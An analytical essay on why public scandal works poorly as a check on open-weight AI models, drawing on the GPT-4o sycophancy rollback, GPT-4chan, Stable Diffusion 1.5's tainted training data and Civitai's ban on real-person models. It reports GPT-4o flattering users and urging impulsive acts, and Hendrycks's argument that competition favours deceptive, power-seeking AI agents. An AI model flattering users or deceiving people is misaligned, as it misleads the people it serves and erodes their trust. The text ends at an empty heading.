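# Open-weight AI models and the limits of public scandal as a check on AI behaviour

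## How scandals change AI products, and what is different about open weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone with suitable hardware can download, run, alter and pass on. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A present-day language model has billions of them. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. ChatGPT and Claude run on hosted models, whose weights the company keeps on its own servers. Users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the company can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once.

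That power gives the public some influence over hosted models. When a chatbot encourages a delusion, or an image generator produces a sexual picture of a real person, journalists write about it, customers complain, and the company has a reason to change the product. Reputational pressure is the loss of customers, partners, staff or political goodwill that follows such exposure. It is much less clear how this pressure can affect a model that thousands of people have already copied, some of whom have published altered versions under pseudonyms.

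*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that these models are often called "open source", but most developers release the weights without the training code or data, and some attach restrictive licences. It also lists benefits of releasing weights. Groups that could never afford to train a large model can adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, outside researchers can look for flaws, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute adds that open models work against the concentration of power, according to an October 2026 MIT Technology Review article relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). The MIT Technology Review article also put open models only a few months behind the best closed ones, so someone who leaves a hosted product for an open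 model gives up little in quality.

### From an official release to a laptop

Most people get open-weight models from a hub, a site that stores and distributes models that others upload. The company Hugging Face runs the largest hub. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on it and drew family trees using the parent models that uploaders declared.

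One of the trees starts from IBM's official release of its language model Granite 3.1. The tree spans five generations and includes 146 derivatives, which are models that somebody made from another model's weights. Eighteen of them, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies, descend directly from IBM's release. The other 128 all descend from just two of those fine-tunes.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes a model's weights and so its behaviour. Developers do it before release to make a raw model helpful and to teach it to refuse some requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again with different examples and aims, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. An uncensored model is a derivative that someone has deliberately changed so that it no longer refuses what the original would.

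A full fine-tune produces a file as large as the original model. A LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that stores only a correction to the original weights, which stay unchanged. A model's weights sit in large tables, and one table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA approximates the desired change to that table as the product of two thin tables, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. The user loads the add-on together with the base model. For image generators, a LoRA typically adds one thing, such as a drawing style or a particular person's face.

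Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, so the result has more than one parent. The simplest way is to average the corresponding weights. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than the other kinds of derivative. Quantising compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. Storing eight billion weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 reduces their size from 16 gigabytes to 4, which fits on an ordinary laptop, though the model loses some quality.

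Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes IBM's Granite to narrate fantasy games and uploads the result under a pseudonym. Someone else uploads a quantised version. A user downloads that version to a laptop and disconnects from the internet. The model still works, and IBM has no account to close and no record of this user.

### The four steps on a hosted product

Public exposure changes what a model does by way of four steps.

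1. Exposure: somebody sees the behaviour and makes it known.
2. Attribution: people trace it to a name.
3. Cost: whoever holds that name loses something by it, or expects to.
4. Repair: the owner changes the model, and the change reaches all users.

An episode at OpenAI in the spring of 2025 shows all four in under a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users reported the behaviour widely, and AI experts and former executives joined in the criticism (VentureBeat, 2025). It was clear to everyone that the model was OpenAI's. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it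 changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This case is unusually clear, but it needs two qualifications. First, OpenAI was watching early usage and internal signals as well as complaints, and it published no figure for lost customers, so nobody can tell how much embarrassment sped up its response. Second, OpenAI fixed the problem only partially. It restored an older model but did not eliminate flattery, which experts described to Fortune (2025) as an industry-wide problem that would take deeper changes in training to remove.

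The episode began when OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the trial before launch, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Users' everyday approval had pushed the model towards flattery until public criticism pushed it back. Behaviour that users dislike will probably fade without any scandal, so scandal should be judged as a check by whether it can change behaviour that many users want.

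### What open weights do to each step

Misuse of open-weight models is harder to expose because people can run them privately. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper (2025) writes that people who make sexual abuse images of children favour open models for this reason, since the models run offline on their own devices and moderators have few chances to step in. But some use remains visible, because many people run open models on internet-facing servers that outsiders can find. Over 293 days, the cybersecurity companies SentinelOne and Censys found thousands of these servers, according to *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Aaj News). Vicens's January 2026 Reuters report on the same research adds that safeguards were missing in hundreds of instances. Derivative models posted on a hub are also public, so a journalist can download and test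 them, though this won't show what their users do with them.

Attribution gets harder with each generation of derivative models. The main source of information about a model on Hugging Face is its model card, which is documentation that the uploader supplies. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates they were generated automatically. Developers can plant identifying patterns in the weights, and researchers are working on ways to infer whether one model descends from another. According to Bengio and colleagues, making these patterns survive later modification is still an unsolved problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models to their origin among those that researchers still need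 to develop. Even a correct trace leads to several parties: the original developer, the fine-tuner, the hub, and perhaps a company that built an app on the model. People may well blame the most visible of these, which may not be the one that made the change.

A scandal can hurt a developer's reputation only if that reputation is worth something. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Passengers care about safety, airlines compete on their records, and after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Someone who uploads a model under a pseudonym has no comparable sales to lose and can replace a discredited name in a few minutes. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that thieves who stole a closed model's weights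 would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that give the leading companies reason to be careful.

Licence data from Laufer and colleagues suggest that the legal constraint is already loose on the hub. In 15% of some 320,000 pairs of parent model and fine-tuned derivative, the two models carry different licences, and the changes are mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms as well. Gemma derivatives that change licence most often switch to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. Laufer and colleagues infer that pressures towards openness outweigh the fear of enforcement. Some of the changes may just be careless form-filling, but that carelessness would also suggest little fear of enforcement.

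Open weights hinder repair more than any other step. A company that hosts its model can fix it for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model, as Bengio and colleagues observe, cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and nobody can recall the copies already made. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering GPT-4o, its rollback would only have made a better version available, and users who enjoyed the flattery would have kept the old one. A hub can still remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues judge that this significantly hinders many casual misusers, but not motivated ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. A developer with a reputation to protect can also act before release. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, by fine-tuning them adversarially to see how dangerous others might make them, and reported that the results stayed below its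 threshold for high capability.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

One could conclude from this that scandal works only on branded, hosted products. A weaker conclusion is that it also works on open-weight models, but less well or on different behaviours.

The strong claim treats a brand and a server as a package, but a supplier can have one without the other. IBM's Granite models carry a brand but don't run on any single server, so public pressure can still shape what IBM releases next. An anonymous seller who rents out access to an uncensored model could repair it for every customer overnight, but has no real brand to protect and can't be identified, so public pressure gives the seller no reason to act. The effect of hub removal on casual users already counts against the strong claim in its purest form, since a hub is a branded company that can make a file harder to find without controlling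 the copies on people's laptops. How much harder, and for how long, can only be judged from particular cases.

### Selection among models

If pressure reaches some models and not others, the behaviours in circulation may change even though no one intends it. Selection here means the process by which some model behaviours become more common because people keep, copy or use the models that show them more than other models. Hendrycks (2023), director of the Center for AI Safety, makes the general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argues that evolution can occur outside biology wherever three conditions set out by the geneticist Richard Lewontin are met: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it spreads, and concludes that competition will favour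 AI agents that deceive, seek power and put their own propagation ahead of human interests.

One of Hendrycks's illustrations involves reputation. Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, came to be known as slow, unstable and insecure, people stopped using it, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Here users drifted off to rival products until the owner gave up. In the GPT-4o case the owner changed the product while the users stayed where they were. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical core of the theory, keeps the two apart:

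w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Let z be 1 for a model that shows some behaviour and 0 for one that does not, and let w, the model's fitness, be the number of copies or successors it leaves. Bars stand for averages. The left side is the change in how common the behaviour is, scaled by average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if models with the behaviour leave more successors than models without it. The last term is the average change between a model and its successors, weighted by fitness, as when a developer trains the behaviour away. OpenAI's rollback falls entirely under the last term, because it replaced the one model in service with another and involved no competition between rivals. With open weights, no single party can make such a replacement for everyone, so a scandal has to influence thousands of separate decisions about which file to download and what to build on it.

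Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. Breeding meets the conditions too, and breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by not letting dogs that bit people reproduce. In their view, AI systems count as domesticated as long as people control their reproduction, and their traits depend on what the breeders want. Only systems that copied themselves without supervision would have "gone feral". Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) explains a similar distinction drawn by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish breeder scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in open environments without human control. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous,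 but they disagree about how near it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no excuse for delay.

Today's open-weight derivatives fit neither scenario very well. A person decides on every fine-tune, merge and download, so the models are not feral. But the many people who make these choices want different things, and no one can overrule them. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, since some people breed dogs to fight. The argument about scandal depends only on selection by human taste, not on the selfish machines of Hendrycks's conclusion.

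Laufer and colleagues offer some evidence that fine-tuning changes models in a consistent direction. Models in the same family resemble each other, as the condition of retention requires, but two fine-tunes of one parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This would not happen if the changes were random, so fine-tuners tend to make similar changes. However, the comparison uses metadata such as licence, language and task rather than the models' behaviour, so it doesn't show whether refusals or flattery drift in the same way.

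### What to count

There are at least four ways to measure how common a behaviour is: by files, downloads, users, or tokens processed (tokens are the words or pieces of words in which language models handle text). These measures can give opposite answers. At the time of Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, the model with the most derivatives on Hugging Face was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, while the most downloaded was a small program that detects explicit images, presumably for moderators. A behaviour found in thousands of files may also have few users. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of just one uncensored type in May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), whereas the flattering GPT-4o was a single model served to hundreds of millions of people.

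Counting files is easy and shows what is available. Download counts are a poor stand-in for the number of users, because one person may download a model many times, or download it once and share it with a whole office. Counts of users and tokens would be the closest measures of harm, but nobody records either for models that run offline.

### Displacement

When a scandal stops a behaviour in one place, some of its users go elsewhere. Displacement is the move of users or files from a place where a behaviour has stopped to one where it continues. Let H be the number of users of the behaviour within reach of public pressure, and O the number out of reach, for instance those who run derivatives at home. A scandal cuts H by a fraction r. Of the rH users who thereby lose the behaviour, a fraction d move to a place where they can still have it. The remaining total is

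H(1 − r) + O + drH

In an invented example, let H = 900, O = 100, r = 0.9 and d = 0.2. Before the scandal there are 1,000 users, 10% of them out of reach. The scandal leaves 90 users in place and takes the behaviour away from 810, of whom 162 move out of reach. That leaves 90 + 100 + 162 = 352 users, of whom 262, or 74%, are out of reach. The behaviour is now much rarer, but what remains is harder to reduce. A second scandal of the same force would remove only 65 of the 352 users, while the first removed 648 of 1,000.

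Most of the rise in that percentage comes from the total shrinking, rather than from people moving. Even with d = 0, the total would fall to 190, and 53% of the remaining users would be out of reach. The total falls whenever d is below 1, so a growing share of hard-to-reach users does not prove that a scandal backfired.

The result depends on whether we count the number of users or the amount of use. Suppose the 162 who move are enthusiasts who each use the behaviour five times as much as anyone else. The number of users still falls by 65%, but the amount of use falls by only 39%, from 1,648 units to 1,000. The calculation also assumes that O stays the same, which amounts to the strong claim, and that nobody new arrives. On the weaker claim, the scandal would shrink O too, though by less than H. Readers also learn from press coverage that a banned model exists, and enough newcomers could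 push the total above its starting level, even with d well below 1.

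## Models withdrawn after a scandal: GPT-4chan and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Two early scandals each ended with an open-weight model disappearing from its original page on Hugging Face. The first model, GPT-4chan, was a language model that imitated a hateful forum, and few people had a practical use for it. Many people and programs already relied on the second, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

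### GPT-4chan

4chan is an anonymous forum whose "politically incorrect" board, /pol/, is notorious for racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model with six billion weights, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) puts the dataset at over 134 million posts. Anyone could download GPT-J and the dataset for free. Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. They made over 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022). Users eventually worked out from the volume of posts that they were dealing with a bot.

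On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the experiment and put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could also try it in the browser. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, alerted a Hugging Face employee the same day. In KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's page, Oakden-Rayner proposed requiring people to register and describe their research before getting access, as they do for some medical data. Kilcher asked for one example of a concrete harm that nobody could have caused with GPT-J or a list of swear words.

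Hugging Face gave way in stages, first switching off the browser demo but leaving the files up. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, wrote in the thread that the posting experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that the model might help researchers study forums like 4chan. Delangue also pointed out that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. That was a weak reason to keep the model up. As The Gradient explains, all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so GPT-4chan's slightly higher score may only mean that fine-tuning had made its answers more random.

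Other users objected that the demo was less dangerous than the model files, which would let someone generate thousands of posts. On 7 June Hugging Face restricted access with a hastily built gate, Fortune (2022) reported. Soon afterwards it blocked downloads indefinitely, according to the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times.

At least one copy was probably public before Hugging Face added the gate. The Internet Archive's record for it, *GPT-4chan Model* (Kilcher, 2022), is timestamped 01:56 on 7 June, and Delangue wrote that the engineers in Paris had started on the gate when they woke up. A user then announced the copy in the discussion thread on Hugging Face. The manual for text-generation-webui, a program for running language models at home, later stated in *GPT-4chan* that the model was no longer on Hugging Face but was available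 elsewhere.

The model and its maker were both publicly known, since Kilcher had announced the project under a real name, but the scandal brought Kilcher little penalty. The video drew 143,000 views within days and became the fifth most watched on the channel, though Kilcher earned no advertising money from it. On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. But Kilcher had worked outside any institution, as Vee points out, so no ethics board had a say. Kilcher tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were just mad about being pranked. Oakden-Rayner, who had criticised the project, received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned, and seems to have suffered more from the scandal than Kilcher did.

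Hugging Face gave in to criticism and closed the main source of GPT-4chan within days, but this only stopped downloads from its own site.

### Why users stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Several organisations contributed to version 1.5, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). The company Runway released it in October 2022, building on work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Stability AI supplied the computing power. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a set of more than five billion web links to images with captions. The nonprofit LAION curated the dataset with funding from Stability AI and Hugging Face.

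About a month later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after filtering most nudity out of the training data. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, said no critic could explain why one model should learn from both explicit images and pictures of children. So Stability AI, which had a reputation to protect, acted on the problem a year before the Stanford finding described below.

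Many users were furious that the nudity filter made porn harder to generate and that copying artists had also become harder, as The Verge reported in *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community, told The Decoder that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw, and that new tools should be no different. Others missed pictures of celebrities, which Stability AI had also cut back, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*.

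The loss of artists' styles had a different cause. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, the part that turns a written prompt into numbers the image generator can use. Willison (2022) explained in *29th November 2022* that many old tricks stopped working as a result, such as adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski to get high-quality fantasy art. Mostaque denied that the company had singled out artists for removal. Willison also noted that version 2.0 responded very well to negative prompts, which tell the model what to leave out. Some of the apparent drop in quality therefore arose because users had to learn a new way of writing prompts.

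Add-ons were another reason to stay with 1.5, since a LoRA made for it does not work with version 2.0. They do little to explain the first wave of anger, because 1.5 was only a month old when 2.0 came out and few add-ons for it can have existed by then. They explain much better why people were still using 1.5 years later, since those who stayed made more add-ons, which gave others a reason to stay.

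Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributed. The filter alone was enough to keep users who wanted explicit images on 1.5, since 2.0 could not easily produce them without further training. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, attributes the continued popularity of 1.5 for explicit images to dissatisfaction with the more filtered versions. Users with no interest in nudity had other good reasons to stay, and their use also kept 1.5 in circulation. In terms of the Price equation, Stability AI changed the behaviour between a model and its successor, but users kept copying and building on the older model.

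### The Stanford finding

In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported with Thorn that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make sexual abuse images of children. That December the Observatory's chief technologist, David Thiel, published a search of LAION-5B for real images of child sexual abuse. The team had to find the images without looking at them, because most US institutions may not legally view such material, even to verify it, according to a 404 Media report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

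The search relied mainly on matching digital fingerprints against databases of known abuse images. Cryptographic fingerprints match only identical files, while perceptual ones, such as those made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match resized or slightly altered images. To find images missing from the databases, Thiel searched for close neighbours of known ones and used machine-learning classifiers. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. 404 Media reported that the search produced 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The researchers thought this was probably an undercount.

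Even so, 1,008 images is about one in every five million entries, and developers had trained Stable Diffusion on only parts of the dataset. *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (The Verge, 2023) reports the researchers' caution that such images don't necessarily influence what a model produces. Thorn identifies another risk in the training data, which combined sexually explicit images of adults with ordinary pictures of children. If that combination is enough to create the risk, the model would have been dangerous even without any abuse images.

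LAION withdrew its datasets when it learned of the finding. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 suspect links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, according to The Decoder. The new version helps anyone who trains a new model on it, but it does not change the weights of a model trained in 2022.

The Stanford researchers recommended that developers retire existing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and that distribution stop "where feasible", as Courthouse News quoted them. Thiel told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that legitimate platforms could stop offering such versions for download.

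### The deletion and the copies

The original stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on a Thursday at the end of August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. That may be true, since the model was almost two years old. But since May, Thorn had also been advising David Evan Harris and David Willner on an essay about hosting platforms' part in spreading the model. An essay in IEEE Spectrum was titled *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The timing is consistent with public pressure, but it doesn't prove that pressure was the reason.

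By 7 September a replacement was on Hugging Face, under a one-member account whose name was almost identical to the model's. The account's page, *SD v1.5*, showed 3.77 million downloads for the copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. The figure can fall because Hugging Face counts only downloads from roughly the past month, and programs that fetch the model automatically can inflate it. Likes, which a person has to click, had reached 886, compared with about 11,100 for Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* shortly before its deletion, though the original had collected its likes over nearly two years.

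Other copies stayed online. Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, converted for Apple's chips, and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*, converted for another system for running models, were both still available a year after the deletion. Two more re-uploads by individuals were online in the summer of 2026. ZXC172 describes one of them, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, as an archive of a model several generations out of date. Having a well-known brand was not enough to make Apple take its version down, perhaps because few people connected a file converter with the scandal.

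Exposure worked for Stable Diffusion 1.5, though the finding about its data came 14 months after the model's release. It worked partly because the dataset was open. Outsiders could not have searched a hosted model's training data this way unless its owner had shared it. Attribution was only partly successful. The names were public, but a university group, two companies, a nonprofit and a hub shared responsibility, and each could point to the others. It is hard to find evidence that the scandal hurt Runway, which retired an old model and gave an unrelated reason. Repair clearly failed. No one changed the weights people were using, and the deletion mostly changed where people downloaded them.

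### Did withdrawal still do some good?

Bengio and colleagues expect removing a model to deter casual users, which is plausible for GPT-4chan. After Hugging Face blocked the model, curious visitors had to find a copy elsewhere and set it up, and many who were only amused by the video probably did not bother.

The case for such an effect is much weaker with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In July 2025 a user asked for help in a Hugging Face forum post, aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, because the original page had disappeared. Another user replied with the address of a repository holding "the same content". On the page of an add-on for 1.5, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai had likewise told people to use another copy, so the withdrawal did little more than briefly confuse these users.

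The deletion did not stop the offenders the Stanford researchers were most worried about either. In November 2024, Thorn still called 1.5 the most popular base model among offenders, although some of its evidence may have predated the deletion. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) still describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice". The British charity's analysts have seen forum members advise one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, where their activity might be traced. The charity also counted 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The continued availability of 1.5 cannot explain that rise, because the model makes still images, but the rise does show that newer tools had greatly extended the problem.

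The other possible benefit is a norm for later releases. The one practical result of GPT-4chan was the access gate that Hugging Face rushed out for it. frzr-labs uses such a gate for *Yotsuba*, a successor trained on over two million /pol/ threads, and says it will give access only to legitimate researchers and safety teams. In August 2026, the model's page showed six downloads in the past month. But frzr-labs also offers a public demo on its own website, so the public can still use the model without access to its weights.

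Despite this example, another developer, v2ray, released two openly downloadable models trained on 4chan posts. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray asked people to use them only for research. The developer left /pol/ out of the training data but gave no ethical reason for doing so, and also remarked that nobody had released a serious 4chan fine-tune for a long time after the original. The scandal may have discouraged people, or perhaps few wanted to make one. Vee had doubted from the start that a few hundred credentialed researchers could set rules for everyone with the tools to train a model.

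The evidence for a norm is better among companies. According to Thorn, ten companies initially committed to its principles for preventing AI-generated child abuse material, including Stability AI, Google, Meta and Civitai, a hub for image models. Runway was not among them. These commitments can affect what the companies train and release next, but the reaction to Stable Diffusion 2.0 showed that users may reject a safer successor while the old weights remain available.

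Hugging Face, the host, blocked GPT-4chan, whereas Runway, the uploader, deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Hugging Face went on hosting copies under other names. The millions of later downloads therefore show how little a developer acting alone can achieve by withdrawing a popular model, but not what would happen if a hub banned such a model and kept removing new uploads.

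## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people and the copies on Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai, the most active site for sharing image models, banned models of real people. Most of these were LoRAs that reproduced a person's face. By July, volunteers had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, which makes this the best case so far for estimating how much a ban moves models to other sites.

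### The Oxford count

People used many of these models to make non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", after checking that such models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

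A count based on uploaders' tags will include some mislabelled models and miss others, but a second team got a very similar count using a different method. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found 33,804 add-ons flagged as a "person of interest" in Civitai's data. They used three language models to identify who each add-on depicted and, after discarding doubtful answers, counted 8,243 different people.

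Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a mixed group. Most were of actors and musicians, but the list also included 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. Among the less downloaded models, the Oxford team found people who were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Anyone with a small set of photographs and a good home computer could make such a model.

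Civitai's rules banned sexual images of real people from the site but allowed the models that could produce them. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (2025), the journalist Emanuel Maiberg described how users downloaded a model of a person from Civitai, combined it elsewhere with one made for explicit images, and posted the results on porn sites and Telegram. The Oxford researchers made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and could not see what happened after a download. Their count of 14.9 million downloads therefore measures demand for likenesses, an unknown part of which was sexual.

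Before the ban, Hugging Face was a minor source of deepfake models. Among Stable Diffusion and Flux variants with more than minimal use, the researchers found 197 deepfake models there in December 2024, compared with 1,884 on Civitai.

### From press reports to a payment deadline

The news site 404 Media had reported on Civitai's role in this trade since 2023. One investigation led Civitai to change its own online image generator. On the day the investigation came out, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, the generator stopped accepting prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. Civitai hosted the generator, so the change reached everyone who used it, but the downloadable models stayed up.

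Pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites, changed much more. In April 2025, it led Civitai to ban depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Civitai also stopped creators from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

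These changes did not satisfy the site's payment processor. On 20 May, Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that card payments would stop in three days, and the processor left a day early. Without cards, people could not start a membership or buy Buzz, the currency they spend on the site. Civitai said it had enough money to last for months. It also refused to reverse the April rules, because other processors had required those rules before they would begin talks.

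The ban followed on 22 May. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) prohibited all depictions of real people, even innocent ones such as fan art of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face. Civitai said specialist payment partners required the change before they would continue talks, and that it had to be finished that week. It also cited new laws, including the European Union's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed days earlier.

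The payment deadline explains the ban better than the laws do. According to Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), the Act gave websites a year to set up a process for removing non-consensual intimate forgeries. It did not require anyone to delete all models of real people within a week. Still, the laws may have made the payment companies more nervous, and Civitai had reason to expect stricter laws.

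The concession eventually helped Civitai get ordinary card payments through the processor Stripe, on a version of its site launched in October 2025. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), a post on Civitai's site, credited the site's improved moderation for the deal.

### The rescue effort

Some users had begun saving models earlier in May, when Civitai first mentioned the pressure from its payment processor. They organised on Discord, and more volunteers joined after Civitai announced the ban. But Civitai hid many models sooner than they expected. One member told Maiberg that "many thousands" could not be backed up, and a prolific maker of non-consensual images complained on Telegram that the removals had really affected them.

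By July the Discord group had hundreds of members, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Members were still finding deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face under generic names that didn't identify the person depicted, so searching the site for a celebrity's name found nothing. Users relied on a separate website that matched the old Civitai listings to the new files.

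404 Media traced the copies using the same website and a spreadsheet from Wagner and Cetinic that listed the deleted models and their fingerprints. The fingerprints were cryptographic, so Hugging Face could in principle have used them to block exact copies but not altered ones.

It was also unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. The company banned sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found no explicit rule against models that merely reproduce a real person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues read the policy more strictly, citing a clause against content published without the consent of the people it represents. That clause would cover nearly all of these models.

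More than a week after the 404 Media report, the copies were still up. Journalists at Transformer, an AI policy publication, then sent Hugging Face links to some of the worst examples. The company removed some of those files but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It left up a video model of an actress, with a description that referred to a film released when she was 15. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and as of 24 July Hugging Face had not banned the ones Transformer identified. Its head of communications said the team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it.

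### How much of the supply moved?

The 5,000 copies and the Oxford study's 35,000 models are counts of different things at different times, so their ratio, about 14%, is a poor estimate of displacement.

The Oxford figure covers models available at the end of 2024, when uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month. At that pace the total would have reached about 46,000 by the ban. This is consistent with the spreadsheet, which 404 Media reported contained at least 50,000 deleted models. The 5,000 copies are 10% of that larger total.

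The 10% figure is a minimum for the share of files that survived. It counts only copies that one news outlet could trace on one hub while volunteers were still uploading, and leaves out those on other sites and on people's own computers. The Oxford figures give an average of more than 430 downloads per model, so somebody probably still had a copy of most of what Civitai deleted.

The share of use that survived could be very different from the share of files that survived. In the Oxford data, the 100 most popular models made up 0.3% of the total but almost 10% of all downloads. A tenth of the files could have met far more than a tenth of the demand if volunteers saved the popular models first, but much less if they saved whatever Civitai had not yet hidden.

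The missing quantity in the displacement formula introduced earlier is d, the fraction of people who lost access and then found it elsewhere. A researcher would need to know how many people used each model before the ban and how many of them used a copy afterwards to estimate it. The public figures aren't enough to do this, and even the two sites' download counts are hard to compare, because Civitai's cover a model's whole lifetime and Hugging Face's do not.

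A more practical approach is to count the images and videos that people post. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) does this for three sites that host sexual deepfakes, after the Take It Down Act and the closure of a larger site, MrDeepFakes. It uses earlier data to estimate how much new material each site would have received without those events, and compares that with what people posted. The study concludes that the supply of such material was resilient. But the Act became law in the same week as Civitai's ban, so these figures cannot isolate the ban's effect.

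### Later evidence

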